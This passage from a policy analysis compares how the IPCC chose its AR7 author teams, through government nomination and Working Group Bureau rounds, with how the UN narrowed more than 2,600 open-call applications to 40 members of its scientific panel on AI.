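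The cap on affiliation is easier to explain, because Oweke reports wide agreement that the Panel needed protection from big technology companies. The protection is weak, since the cap limits the number of members from each employer but not from the industry as a whole. By his count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Paragraph 2 of the resolution also addresses this worry by requiring candidates to disclose conflicts of interest.

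### Aims or hard limits

The IPCC's only numerical requirement is a minimum, which guarantees a group some seats, while the UN's are maximums, which stop a group from taking too many. The UN allows at most two members per nationality, so its 40 seats must go to people of at least 20 nationalities if each member counts under one, but all 20 countries could be rich. The IPCC's minimum prevents a chapter team from coming entirely from rich countries, but it would allow one country to take all the remaining seats in the chapter.

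A cap of two experts per country would not work for the IPCC. Working Group I's 193 experts hold 62 citizenships, and two experts from each of those countries would make only 124. The IPCC could instead limit each country's share of a chapter team, but its member governments have not done so.

The main advantage of a hard limit is that anyone with a list of the members and their nationalities can check it, even without knowing anything about AI. A limit also protects the person who chooses. If a powerful government presses for a third seat, the Secretary-General can refuse without judging the candidate, and the same rule applies to every other government.

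Governments have more reason to want limits when they do not control the selectors. IPCC member governments elect the Bureau and can replace its members at the next election, so they can leave it some judgement. In the UN talks, governments lost their elected half of the Appointment Committee in Rev 2, and the first limits on membership of the 40-seat panel appeared in Rev 3, less than three weeks later. This is the order one would expect if the limits were compensation for that loss, though it does not prove that they were.

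A cap on members per country excludes the most expertise when experts are concentrated in a few countries. The third-best candidate from the United States or China may know more about some branch of AI than anyone from a country with no member yet, but the cap still excludes that person.

The General Assembly also did not define "nationality" or "affiliation", which makes its limits on them unclear. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two members each from Germany and the United States. If every citizenship counts, Ressa, a dual citizen, is a third American and the Panel exceeds the limit of two. If only one counts, someone has to decide which, and a candidate with two passports has a better chance than a candidate with one. "Affiliation" is equally unclear for a professor who spends one day a week at a company.

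Aims avoid these problems because they leave room for judgement. When only a handful of people know a subject, a Working Group Bureau can accept a less balanced chapter. It can also respond to new concerns without waiting for 195 governments to amend Appendix A. In 2025 the Working Group I Bureau paid special attention to people who could represent Indigenous and local knowledge, a group that Appendix A does not mention.

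But nobody can show that a Bureau has failed to aim for balance. According to the IPCC, women made up 27% of the experts whom Working Group I selected for AR6 and 43% of those it selected for AR7, though the rule on gender balance had not changed. The rise suggests that selectors can do much better under the same rule, especially when more women are nominated, as happened here. But if 27% was compatible with aiming for balance, it is hard to know what share would not have been. The duty to report makes a low figure visible, but without a target to compare it with, governments can only say that they had hoped for a higher one.

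For the UN Panel, governments set firm numbers only for countries and employers, and banned UN staff outright. They could also have required at least 16 women and 16 men, since gender is as easy to count as nationality. The choice between an aim and a limit therefore does not depend only on what is easy to count. The limits apply to groups that governments might suspect of trying to capture the Panel, so they seem meant more to prevent domination than to achieve balance.

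That is a reasonable use for limits, and two per country is a simple way to reassure 193 governments about a list that one official draws up. But most of paragraph 3 consists of aims, and for these the General Assembly left out the IPCC's best safeguard, a duty to explain how the selection was made. The Secretary-General had to weigh expertise, disciplines, regions, gender and levels of technology against each other, but he did not have to tell anyone how he had done it. Requiring him to publish a few pages on how he had applied the criteria would not have taken away any seats or excluded any candidates.

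## Gathering candidates by government nomination or open call

Selectors can choose only from the names they receive. If a hydrologist in Chad never hears that the IPCC is looking for authors, or if her ministry ignores her application, a Working Group Bureau cannot choose her, even if it wants more African authors. The IPCC leaves most of the search to governments, while the UN invited anyone to apply for a seat on its AI Panel.

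### The IPCC's call for nominations

IPCC member governments agreed on the chapter outlines for AR7 at the end of February 2025. On 7 March the IPCC (2025) wrote to the focal points, or to the foreign ministries of countries without one, to ask for names. They had until midnight on 17 April, just under six weeks, and the IPCC accepted no late nominations.

Scientists could not apply to the IPCC themselves. In a press release on 11 March, the IPCC (2025) said that governments, observer organisations and members of its Bureau could submit names through its website, and told scientists to contact a focal point.

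Each nomination had to list the chapters and roles the person was a candidate for, and include a list of publications and a CV in English of no more than four pages. Listing the chapters helps a Bureau that needs a glacier specialist for one chapter, because it can start with the people nominated for it. An expert could be a candidate in more than one Working Group, with a separate form for each.

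Candidates also had to consider whether they had time for the job. Lead authors would attend four meetings between 2025 and 2028, each a week long. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a global network of science academies, estimated in a guide for applicants that a coordinating lead author would need two and a half to three months over three years. Review editors would need 15 to 20 days a year.

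The IPCC expected whoever nominated an author to pay for that author's travel. It reserved its trust fund for authors from developing countries and economies in transition whose governments might not be able to pay. A few plane tickets are a minor expense for a rich country's government, but a small observer organisation that nominates 20 people could face a large bill if the Bureau chooses several of them.

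The IPCC's total of 3,771 nominees counts some people two or three times. It is the sum of the nominations to Working Group I (1,019), Working Group II (1,541) and Working Group III (1,211). The IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025) notes that many experts were candidates in more than one group.

The IPCC invites unsuccessful nominees to review drafts of the report. It also planned to look through the whole pool of nominees for people to attend its expert meetings.

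### Applying through the British focal point

The British government published its call on 11 March and set a deadline of 10 April. Applicants filled in the form for their Working Group and emailed it to the energy ministry with a CV. The focal point then had one week to read the applications and send names to the IPCC.

According to the UK government's guide for experts, *Contributing to the IPCC*, the focal point reviews each application and nominates anyone who meets the selection criteria, which suggests a minimum standard rather than a competition. But the criteria in the British call are the ones the IPCC uses to build teams, and some of them, such as gender balance, can't be applied to an individual. In practice the focal point has to judge each applicant's expertise and use some discretion about the rest.

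The UK government also said it valued nominations of people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQ+ people and people with disabilities, groups that the IPCC's own list of aims does not mention. Experts who are not nominated can still review drafts, or contribute a passage if a chapter's authors ask them.

Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, counted 59 AR7 authors who work at British institutions, more than in any other country. Of these, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Some may have been nominated from outside Britain, so the figure does not show how many people the British focal point put forward. IPCC scientists have told Carbon Brief, which published the analysis, that experts from poorer countries often find it easier to apply through institutions in richer ones.

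### When a focal point does not pass on a name

Tandon describes focal points in general as assessing applications and forwarding only some of them. The IPCC's statistics start with nominations, so they leave out everyone a focal point turned down. This makes this first stage of selection the hardest to study.

The available evidence is old, but it points to a large gap between countries in whether they nominate experts. In a survey that the IPCC reported in 2009, only half of the focal points from developing countries and economies in transition had nominated anyone for the Fourth Assessment Report, compared with more than 90% of those from developed countries.

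Some of the scientists who complained about their focal points to the 2010 review committee thought that officials did not know who the best people were, and others thought that officials put politics ahead of science. The first problem is much easier to fix. *AR7 Idea Generation Workshop* (De Meyer, Steller and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting in London in September 2023, where about 170 policymakers, practitioners and IPCC authors discussed AR7. Focal points at the meeting suggested mapping the scientists in their countries, contacting them directly and building national networks. Some focal points had presumably not been taking these basic steps.

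A scientist whose government dislikes her work needs a nominator outside the government, which is the main reason the observer route matters. The InterAcademy Partnership advised applicants to try a focal point first. If they got no reply, it suggested sending a reminder and perhaps also approaching an observer organisation, since the IPCC accepts more than one nomination per person. It told scientists from developing countries who live in Europe to contact the focal points of both countries. The Partnership is itself an observer organisation and offered to help people who could find no other nominator.

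Candidates nominated by observer organizations do not seem to be at a disadvantage. Future Earth, an international research network, nominated 27 people for AR7, and the Working Group Bureaus chose five of them (19%), compared with 18% of all nominations. Five people are too few to prove much, and some of them may also have been nominated by a government.

The 34 Bureau members can also nominate candidates, and they may know good people whom governments have overlooked. But members then help to judge their own nominees, and scientists outside their professional circles are unlikely to benefit.

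### Webinars to widen the pool

In 2024 the IPCC drew up a plan to bring more authors and reviewers into AR7, especially from developing countries (IPCC, 2024). As part of this plan, the Working Group Bureaus and local institutions ran almost 20 webinars while the call was open. The organisers explained how the IPCC works and what each report would cover, then took questions. Most webinars were regional, but there were also sessions for small islands and for Indigenous peoples. The IPCC said it aimed to attract women, early-career scientists and practitioners, as well as people from developing countries.

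The webinars came rather late. The first took place on 31 March, more than three weeks into a six-week call, and many focal points had set deadlines earlier than the IPCC's. Kenya's deadline was 14 April, the day before a webinar that Working Group II lists for East Africa. Kenyans who attended the region's earlier session, on 31 March, would have had two weeks to seek their government's nomination.

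Two of the Working Groups have published the number of nominations from each region for both AR6 and AR7. Their combined totals show which regions had more nominations for AR7 than for AR6.

| Region | AR6 nominations | AR7 nominations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 155 | 286 | +85% |
| South America | 130 | 214 | +65% |
| Asia | 489 | 670 | +37% |
| Europe | 671 | 824 | +23% |
| South-West Pacific | 174 | 196 | +13% |
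| North and Central America, Caribbean | 329 | 370 | +12% |
| Total, Working Groups I and II | 1,948 | 2,560 | +31% |

The growth in Africa is consistent with the webinars having worked, since seven of the 18 on Working Group II's list were for parts of Africa. The other regions fit this explanation less well. South America shared one session with the rest of the Americas, yet its nominations rose by almost two-thirds. The South-West Pacific had two sessions of its own and another for Singapore and its neighbours, but its nominations hardly grew. Climate research has also expanded since AR6, and some governments may have tried harder. The webinars probably helped, but these figures are not enough to measure their effect.

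The share of women among nominees also rose, from 25% to 32% in Working Group I and from 32% to 44% in Working Group II. (The IPCC gives the earlier figure for Working Group II as 37%, but 332 women among 1,037 nominees is 32%.) In both groups, 83% of the AR7 nominees had never held any of the three author posts, up from about three-quarters.

Even after this growth, Africa supplied only 11% of the nominations in the two groups, although it has more than a quarter of the IPCC's member countries. Scientists who learn about the call from a webinar still need someone to nominate them.

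### The United States stops nominating

The United States, which had always supplied many IPCC authors, has nominated no experts since February 2025. The State Department had nominated American experts under every previous administration, according to *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*, a page from the American Geophysical Union. The department has also stopped paying for authors to attend meetings. The United States stayed away from the IPCC's session in Hangzhou that February, the first it had missed since the organisation began in 1988.

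Ten American universities, colleges and research institutions responded by forming the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by AGU. Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025) reported that they did so soon after the government decided not to send delegates to Hangzhou. All ten were already registered observers, so they could nominate people without waiting for the IPCC to admit them. Pamela McElwee of Rutgers University, who chairs the alliance, told Inside Climate News (*Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*) that the organisers had set up an application portal in late February and early March without knowing whether there would be a federal process.

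The portal opened on 20 March and, according to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, closed to applications on 4 April. AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025) invited researchers to nominate themselves. American citizens anywhere and foreigners working at American institutions could apply. The alliance says it sent the IPCC 284 nominations (282 in a later statement), and it gathered most or all of them in those 15 days. They made up about one in 13 of all the nominations the IPCC received.

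Fewer Americans became authors than in the previous cycle, but the size of the drop depends on who counts as American. Tandon counts people by where they work and finds 55 authors at American institutions, down from 74 in Carbon Brief's equivalent analysis for AR6. Inside Climate News gives 46 from the IPCC's records, probably because it counts by citizenship. The alliance's figure of more than 70 covers both groups and includes people on IPCC committees.

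Tandon's comparison is the most useful because it uses the same method for both reports. AR7 has fewer authors than AR6, so the number from American institutions would probably have fallen anyway. If those institutions had kept their share of the total, they would have about 68 authors, 13 more than they do.

The missing government nominations do not seem to explain the whole shortfall. In Working Groups I and II, nominations from the region that includes the United States rose from 329 to 370, while the number of authors chosen from it fell from 89 to 78. Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean may account for the rise, and Working Group III has not published figures by region. McElwee said that the lack of federal support could not explain all of the decline, which she did not mind because it had "made space for other folks". Inside Climate News reports that the Fifth Assessment Report had 210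 American authors, so most of the long-term fall probably happened while the State Department was still nominating people.

The clearest loss is among government scientists. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency for weather and ocean research, had eight authors in AR6. It has one in AR7, who was due to retire at the end of April 2025, according to the IPCC's list. A report that Tandon cites says President Trump had ordered NOAA scientists to stop work on IPCC assessments. Federal scientists nominated by a university would still need the government's permission to take part.

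The alliance helped with the problem of travel by raising money with AGU for authors' trips. Chris Field, a former co-chair of Working Group II, told Carbon Brief that several philanthropies had helped too.

The Trump administration's announcement on 7 January 2026 that it was leaving the IPCC made little difference to AR7, whose authors had started work the month before. The IPCC is not a treaty, so it has no formal procedure for leaving. A government leaves by no longer attending, nominating or paying, and the United States had already stopped doing all three. The IPCC responded that participation is open to all members of the UN and the World Meteorological Organization, "with or without a formal announcement". A later American government could therefore resume nominations at any time. Meanwhile, the alliance has taken over nominations for other IPCC reports as well, and in December 2025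 it nominated 33 people for one on methods of removing and storing carbon dioxide.

The American case shows that observer organisations can stand in for a government in nominating experts, but the conditions were unusually good. The country had ten observer institutions ready to act, a large scientific society with staff to run a portal, and donors who would pay for flights. Scientists in poor countries with unresponsive focal points need the observer route most, but they are unlikely to have any of these resources.

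### The UN's open call

The UN opened its call for the AI Panel on 25 September 2025 and closed it on 31 October. Applicants had to complete an online form and email a CV of no more than three pages, both in English. The UN said it would not consider anyone who did only one. Unlike the IPCC, it did not ask people to apply for a particular chapter or role. The fields it listed were very broad, and one heading covered drug development, smart cities and online disinformation.

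This breadth suited a panel whose members would each have to cover several subjects, but it gave applicants little idea of which expertise the selectors still needed. A specialist in AI for agriculture, for example, could not tell how many people she was competing with.

Governments could still nominate candidates, since the General Assembly had told the Secretary-General to give their nominations "due consideration". But the call described no separate procedure for these nominations, and every candidate had to send in a form and a CV, even with a government's support. The United Nations says that all 40 members came from the people who answered the call.

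The UN received more than 2,600 applications for the AI panel from over 140 countries. That is about 65 per seat, compared with fewer than six nominations per author selected for AR7.

| | IPCC (AR7) | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Call open | 7 March to 17 April 2025 | 25 September to 31 October 2025 |
| Who submits the name | A focal point, observer organisation or Bureau member | The candidate |
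| What the candidate applies for | Particular chapters and roles | Membership of the Panel |
| Documents | Form, list of publications and CV of up to four pages, in English | Online form and CV of up to three pages, in English |
| Size of pool | 3,771 nominations | More than 2,600 applications |
| Places | 664 | 40 |

### Whom each route leaves out

With an open call, no government official can block an application, but no official is responsible for finding applicants either. The IPCC can write to a named office in most countries, called a focal point, and expect it to pass the message on. A good focal point will also approach suitable scientists who would never have put themselves forward. People hear about an open call through colleagues, employers or professional networks, so an AI researcher at a large laboratory is more likely to learn of it than a lecturer at a provincial university.

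The UN's call nevertheless drew applicants from many countries. If all the countries the UN counted are member states, at most about 50 of the 193 had no applicant. Working Group II, only one of the IPCC's three working groups, received nominations from 117 countries. But the number of countries is a weak measure of reach, because a country with one applicant counts as much as a country with 300.

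A better test would be the share of applicants from each region, and the IPCC has been more open about this than the UN. Its Working Groups reported how many of their nominees were women, newcomers or people from developing countries, and two of the groups gave figures by region. The UN's FAQ describes the geographic spread of applicants as broad but gives only the two totals. If hardly anyone from central Africa applied, outsiders could not tell from those totals, and the UN would be under less pressure to attract more applicants from there next time.

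The lack of pay narrows both pools. A professor with a permanent job can often treat the work as part of it, and a large company may be glad to lend an employee to the UN, but a freelance consultant loses income for every day she spends on a report. The IPCC told nominators that they should cover travel, so a candidate backed by a government could expect some help. An applicant to the UN Panel had no sponsor unless she found one. Some people who would have made good members must have decided not to apply because the three-year term was unpaid.

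Both bodies also required applications in English, which take some candidates longer than others. A fluent speaker with an up-to-date CV could finish the UN application in an evening, while someone who works in French or Arabic may first have to summarize their career in three pages of English. The IPCC held some of its webinars in other languages, including one in French for West Africa, but candidates still had to apply in English. For the IPCC, this requirement probably excludes few people who could otherwise have served, since its authors also write and meet in English. The greater loss is of experts who know the research in other languages but cannot work in English, and changing the application form would not bring them in.

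The UN's open call protects better against hostile or careless governments, because no one needs permission to apply. The IPCC could get much of the same benefit by letting scientists apply directly to the Working Groups and making government nomination optional. A small staff would then have more applications to read. The InterAcademy Partnership told applicants in 2025 that the IPCC's secretariat did not have the capacity to receive their applications. Member governments would also have to give up some control over which of their citizens the Bureau can consider, and many would probably refuse.

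The UN could improve its open call without help from governments. It could hold regional webinars early in the next call and publish a breakdown of who applied. It could also find other work for unsuccessful candidates, as the IPCC does. More than 2,500 applicants did not get a seat, and the Panel is free to consult outside experts.

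## How the IPCC Bureau builds chapter teams

When nominations for AR7 closed on 17 April 2025, the IPCC had less than eleven weeks to choose authors for all three Working Group reports. Each Working Group Bureau designed its own procedure, but all three worked in rounds. Members first picked names from the full pool, then put teams together from those picks, mostly by email and video call. They met in Geneva at the end of June to settle the lists.

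### Working Group I, step by step

Working Group I had 1,019 nominees for ten chapters. According to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025), the group's staff spent the first week compiling the nominations and mapping the nominees' expertise, using keywords the Bureau members had already agreed on. The keywords probably resembled the fields listed in the IPCC's *AR7 Climate Change* for the meeting that drafted the outlines, such as climate modelling, carbon budgets and tipping points.

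With a map like this, a Bureau member can look up everyone who works on ice sheets without going through the whole pool of nominees. The members had 22 days, from 28 April to 19 May, to name 15 experts for each chapter, including three possible coordinating lead authors. To read every CV, they would have had to read about 46 a day. The members received the full list, so the mapping excluded nobody, but they could easily miss a nominee whose keywords described her work badly.

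In this round the vice-chairs concentrated on particular chapters and the co-chairs on particular regions. The IPCC does not explain this division, but there are sensible reasons for it. Judging candidates for a chapter takes specialist knowledge, and the vice-chairs, who outnumber the co-chairs, can cover more fields between them. A region's share of places on the chapter teams can only be judged across all ten chapters, which the co-chairs already oversee. The arrangement may also have discouraged vice-chairs from advocating for the regions whose Bureau seats they fill, though the co-chairs fill regional seats too.

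The first picks became a Long List, and the members chose again from it between 21 May and 2 June. For most chapters, each member could probably name three coordinating lead authors, five lead authors and one review editor. The number of lead authors rose to six for Chapters 3 and 7, and to seven for Chapter 4. These numbers probably weren't the intended team sizes, because they add up to only nine to eleven people per chapter and the finished teams average 19.

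On 6 June the co-chairs, Robert Vautard and Xiaoye Zhang, sent round the results of this second round with their own suggested team for every chapter. The Bureau agreed on the coordinating lead authors at a meeting on 10 June, and members had until 16 June to comment by email on the rest. The co-chairs then revised the teams. Members received the new version on 25 June and finalised it in Geneva on 30 June and 1 July.

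The co-chairs had the most influence in these later rounds because they wrote each draft and the other members responded to it. But the other members had already chosen candidates twice before they saw the co-chairs' teams, so they had their own candidates to defend.

### How the other two groups worked

Working Group III had 1,211 nominees for 15 chapters, and its staff compiled and mapped them in four days over the Easter weekend. Bureau members then ranked the nominees independently until 30 May, according to the group's *Progress Reports* (IPCC, 2025). Each member aimed to find one coordinating lead author, four lead authors and one review editor per chapter. They discussed coordinating lead authors online on 2 and 3 June and lead authors on 25 June, and left review editors until last.

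When Bureau members rank candidates independently, their rankings show how far they agree before anyone has tried to persuade them. If most members separately pick the same energy economist, the case for her is strong. A junior member's choice also counts as much as a co-chair's. But members working alone cannot balance a team. Each might leave it to the others to find someone from Central Asia, and the team could end up with no one from the region.

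Choosing the coordinators first lets the Bureau pick lead authors who fill the gaps. If both coordinators are economists, the lead authors have to supply the engineering expertise, and if both are men, the Bureau will want more women among the rest. Working Group III also looked for coordinators who could lead an international team, which is hard to judge from a list of publications. Working Group I did much the same, except that its co-chairs suggested complete teams before the Bureau agreed on the coordinators.

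Working Group II had the most nominees, 1,541, and the most to fill, with 20 chapters and a separate set of technical guidelines. According to its part of the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025), each Bureau member picked 60 people across the whole report, less than 4% of the pool. From these picks, the co-chairs, Winston Chow and Bart van den Hurk, proposed coordinating lead authors and later whole teams. Where the picks lacked a field or a region, the co-chairs went back to the full list, so nominees whom no member had picked could still be chosen. Bureau members pointed out gaps and overlaps in the draft teams and suggested names to fix them. They also received statistics on the balance within and across chapters, so they could see the effect of each round of changes.

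| Step | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff prepare the list | 18–25 April | After 17 April | 17–21 April |
| Members' first choices | 15 per chapter, 28 April–19 May | 60 each across the report | Independent ranking, 21 April–30 May |
| Second round of choices | 21 May–2 June | None | None |
| Coordinating lead authors | Agreed on 10 June | Co-chairs propose, Bureau discusses | Discussed on 2–3 June |
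| Rest of the team | Co-chairs propose on 6 June, revise by 25 June | Co-chairs propose and revise | Lead authors discussed on 25 June |
| Final meeting in Geneva | 30 June–1 July | 30 June–1 July | 30 June–2 July |

Because many experts were candidates in more than one group, two groups could each build a chapter around the same person. At an IPCC Executive Committee meeting in May, a Working Group II co-chair suggested that the groups share lists to prevent this (IPCC, 2025). By June the groups were meeting in pairs to sort out their coordinating lead authors. Working Group II also considered letting a lead author in one group serve as a contributing author in another, so that both could use the same expert.

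Coordination also matters for geographic balance. Two of the IPCC's Vice-Chairs warned at the May meeting against giving too many places to certain countries. It is just as easy to leave out a small country, since each of the three groups can assume that another will include it.

### From the outline to a team

Governments had agreed on the outlines before the IPCC asked for names, so the Bureaus looked for people to fit each chapter's subject. Working Group II listed the expertise it needed and matched the list to its outline. The InterAcademy Partnership told applicants that their expertise should be directly relevant to a chapter's expected contents, and that relevant peer-reviewed publications were among the most important factors.

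Working Group I's outline starts with a chapter on framing and sources. Chapters 2 to 4 cover changes so far, their causes and the processes behind them, and Chapters 5 to 8 cover possible futures. The last two chapters assess topics that matter for judging risks, cutting emissions and adapting. If the Bureau had ranked all 1,019 nominees by research quality and taken the first 193, it might have had 40 excellent atmospheric modellers and nobody who could assess ice sheets. In a chapter that already has three modellers, a fourth adds less than the first ice specialist, even if the modeller is the better scientist.

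The Bureau weighs a nominee's region, gender and IPCC experience against the rest of the chapter team. A Brazilian newcomer improves the balance of a team of European veterans, but does little for a team that already has two Brazilians and a dozen newcomers. The Bureau therefore cannot say which of two nominees is the better choice until it knows who else will be in the chapter.

For example, Chapter 7, on projections of regional climate and extremes, needs people who can project heat, rainfall, storms and sea level for particular parts of the world. The IPCC also plans an interactive atlas that will draw especially on Chapters 3 and 7, which may be why members could name an extra lead author for each. Chapter 7's lead authors include Angélique Melet, who heads the ocean climate team at Mercator Ocean, a French ocean forecasting centre, and has expertise in past and future sea level rise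 and in extreme events. A second sea level specialist would duplicate much of her expertise, so the next seat could go to an expert on monsoon rain, whom the Bureau might well find in India or West Africa. In cases like this, the Bureau can balance regions without losing expertise, because the chapter needs people who know different regions. Regional balance is harder to achieve in a chapter on a narrow field that only a few laboratories study.

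Review editors check the chapter teams' work. Those for Chapter 9, on how the Earth system responds as temperatures stabilise, include Govindasamy Bala of India, whom Future Earth nominated, and Inés Camilloni of Argentina, a vice-chair of Working Group I. Another of the group's vice-chairs, Nana Ama Browne Klutse of Ghana, is a review editor of Chapter 8, according to the Degrees Initiative, which funds research on solar geoengineering in developing countries. Working Group II also appoints its vice-chairs as review editors and describes this as an established practice that draws on their experience.

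Vice-chairs know the procedures well, and the workload for review editors is heavy enough to put others off. But a vice-chair who helps choose a chapter's authors and then serves as its review editor has to judge whether her own appointees took criticism seriously. And if the Bureau counted review editors, Bala and Camilloni would be enough to meet the usual minimum of two from developing countries.

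The size of a team limits how balanced it can be. Working Group III has about 15 people per chapter, compared with 19 in Working Group I. Working Group II's chapters average between 11 and 12, assuming it assigned 20 people to its guidelines as planned. A team that small has little room for a second expert in any field or from any region.

Money is another limit. Governments approved trust fund money for 130 trips by Working Group II authors from developing countries and economies in transition, and the group said it had considered the funding limits when weighing geography. When the IPCC (2025) wrote to governments about the finished lists on 15 August, it warned that the fund might support only a limited number of people. A scientist from Malawi whom the Bureau appoints will have much less influence on the chapter if nobody pays for her flights.

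### What the IPCC publishes about its choices

In the August letter, the IPCC gave governments the total numbers of people nominated and selected, told them where to find the names and repeated the general criteria. Anyone can look up who is in each chapter and in what role. The Working Groups have also published their timetables, along with statistics on the pool and the final selection. They have not published scores, members' rankings or the lists from the middle rounds, and the IPCC does not give rejected nominees individual reasons.

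A hydrologist who was turned down therefore cannot tell whether the Bureau thought her work was weak, the chapter already had enough hydrologists, or the last place went to someone else from her country. Her government's focal point doesn't know either, and so has little information to help decide whom to nominate next time.

Publishing individual judgements would do more harm than good. Bureau members would be less frank about colleagues they expect to meet at conferences, and a low score would damage a scientist's reputation even if she had lost her place only because of who else was in the team. The IPCC could, without harming anyone, publish how many women, newcomers and people from each region were on the full list, the Long List and the final list. Women had a larger share of Working Group I's final list than of its nominees, but outsiders cannot tell whether members favoured women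 in their first picks or made substitutions near the end. Working Group II's staff and co-chairs already produced similar statistics for their own Bureau, so the extra work would be small.

### Refusals and gaps

Working Group I invited 193 experts in July, just after the final meeting, and two declined. The Bureau members met again to agree on replacements. Very few declined, probably because nominees had to consider whether they had time before agreeing to be nominated. The other two groups have not published how many experts declined. Working Group III listed 222 experts in the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), the same number as in October 2025, so it had either lost nobody or replaced those who left.

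A replacement has to fill the gap in region, gender or expertise that the first person left. If the only woman from South America in a chapter says no, the next-best candidate in her field may be a man from Germany, and appointing him would undo some of the balance that the Bureau had spent weeks on. For a separate task group on data, selected at the same time and limited to 20 members, the secretariat recommended a reserve list because nobody could predict the region, gender or expertise of those who would decline (IPCC, 2025). Reserves are harder to prepare for 664 authors, since each chapter would need several to cover the different gaps that could arise.

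People also drop out after accepting. This was a theme of the responses in the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), a survey of Working Group I's previous authors. The risk is probably greater for authors in poorer countries. Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers take leading role in major IPCC climate report* includes a comment that most scientists in the global South are paid to teach and deliver services, which makes it very hard to find time for the IPCC.

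A team can lack expertise even when everyone chosen for it is present. The team writing another IPCC report, on short-lived pollutants that affect the climate, first met in Bilbao in March 2025. The meeting revealed gaps in the team's expertise, and the IPCC invited 27 more people. Evidently, even a careful reading of the outline had not been enough to predict what the writing would require. When the Bureau reviewed its rules in February 2026, van den Hurk suggested allowing for a second round of selection in every cycle. Jim Skea, the IPCC's Chair, replied that adding authors partway through already happens and needs no rule change.

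Another way to correct an imbalance is to add chapter scientists, early-career researchers who support a team without being authors. More than 5,000 people applied through a programme for developing countries, and the organisers chose 57, according to Working Group II's update in the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026). Şiir Kılkış, a Bureau member, proposed giving priority to chapter scientists from regions with too few authors. That would give more people experience of the IPCC, and some might become authors in the next cycle. But the IPCC's rules do not mention chapter scientists, so adding them involves a region in the chapter's work but gives it no authority over the text.

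### How much discretion the Bureau should have

Governments added to the list of aims in Appendix A after the outside review of 2010, but some Bureau members still find the rules too loose. The IPCC (2026) collected their complaints for a review of its principles.

The most basic complaint is that it is unclear who selects the chapter teams. Appendix A gives the job to the Working Group Bureaus, but the terms of reference for the IPCC Bureau can be read as giving it to all 34 members. Skea reported "genuine confusion" about this during the current cycle. The IPCC's descriptions of the process also differ. According to its August letter, the Working Group Bureaus developed the final lists and presented them to the full Bureau on 2 July. According to Working Group I's web page, the IPCC Bureau finalised them.

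In practice the Working Group Bureaus chose the experts. The secretariat had planned a single day for the full Bureau to hear about the three Working Groups' lists in the morning, refine them over lunch and finish in the afternoon. That was too little time to reconsider 664 people, especially with the data group on the same agenda. Still, the full Bureau is the only body that sees all three lists and could notice a country that every group had left out. If it has no clear power to change the lists, its members can only ask the co-chairs to look again.

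Other complaints concern the criteria. Some members want explicit aims for including early-career researchers and for balance within regions, so that a few large countries do not take all of a continent's places. The Working Groups already consider some of these things, but not uniformly. Aida Diongue and Ladislaus Chang'a asked for every group to apply the criteria on early-career researchers that some had already adopted. Kenya, in the IPCC's *Review of Principles* (2026), also called for standard criteria across the groups. They have a good case, because an early-career scientist could have a better chance in one group than in another without knowing it.

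Eduardo Calvo was more worried about which views were represented on a team than which countries. He argued that Bureau meetings should be more scientific and less bureaucratic, so that members understand which views a team is missing. This is a fair criticism of any procedure that relies on statistics. Members can see from a spreadsheet that a chapter has no Africans, but they need to know the literature to see that all its economists belong to the same school of thought.

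The Bureau has good reasons to want some freedom in choosing authors. Each choice depends on the others, so no formula could rank nominees in advance. The three working groups also have different needs, and Working Group II wanted practitioners as well as academics. Cromwell Lukorito suggested sub-criteria to ease the tension between region and expertise. These could list what a Bureau should consider, but the Bureau would still have to decide whether a particular chapter should give up its second glaciologist for its first author from the Pacific.

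The Bureau's freedom in choosing experts also protects it from governments, because a very detailed rule would give each government more grounds to contest a name it disliked. When the Executive Committee planned the selection in April 2025, some members expected the Working Group Bureaus to meet without government representatives (IPCC, 2025). In June the committee heard again that the choice belonged to Bureau members "and not their government representatives".

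However, the Bureau is exposed to political pressure, and its discretion makes that pressure harder to see. At the same June meeting, in a discussion that touched on gaps in the data group's list, the committee heard that the IPCC should keep fundraising in mind when it deals with governments, including during selection. Governments that felt no ownership of the IPCC might stop paying or taking part. That is a real concern for an organisation short of money, but it has nothing to do with whether a nominee can assess the research, and Appendix A does not list it among the aims.

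The case for discretion is much stronger when a Bureau compares people for a particular chapter than when it decides which aims count. Governments could agree one list of aims for all three groups and state which Bureau makes the final decision, without intervening in individual choices. They could have started in Bangkok in March 2026 but postponed the review to later sessions, as EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* (2026) reported.

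## How the UN cut 2,600 applications to 40 members

The UN closed its open call on 31 October 2025. Over the next 96 days, UN officials turned down more than 98% of the applicants, and on 4 February 2026 António Guterres sent the General Assembly a list of 40 names. The UN has disclosed which offices reviewed the applications and the order in which they weighed the criteria, but it has released far less detail than the IPCC's Working Groups did about their selection rounds.

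### Review by three UN offices

According to Guterres, ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies carried out an "independent review" of the candidates. ITU sets technical standards for telecommunications. UNESCO deals with education, science and culture, and has a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, heads the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

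Together, these offices cover much of the subject, from network engineering to ethics. But they are staffed mainly by officials, whereas the people who choose IPCC authors are scientists. Officials can count publications and prizes, but it usually takes a specialist to recognise that a little-known researcher has changed how people test AI models. Guterres did not say whether the offices had asked outside specialists for help.

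The review was not independent of the UN, though it may well have been independent of governments and companies. Gill's office answers to Guterres, who drew up the final list. All three offices also provide staff for the Panel's secretariat, so they helped to choose the people they would later serve. They had good reason to want capable members, but perhaps also members who would be easy to work with. The General Assembly's ban prevents UN employees from serving on the Panel, but it doesn't prevent UN agencies from helping to select its members.

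The workload was manageable. One person would have had to read about 27 applications a day, including weekends and holidays, to get through them all, and three offices could share the work. Comparing the applications was probably harder, because nobody had applied for a particular role. The reviewers had to weigh a specialist in computer vision against a specialist in children's rights, and they had no chapter outline from which to work out how many of each they needed.

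### Expertise first, balance second

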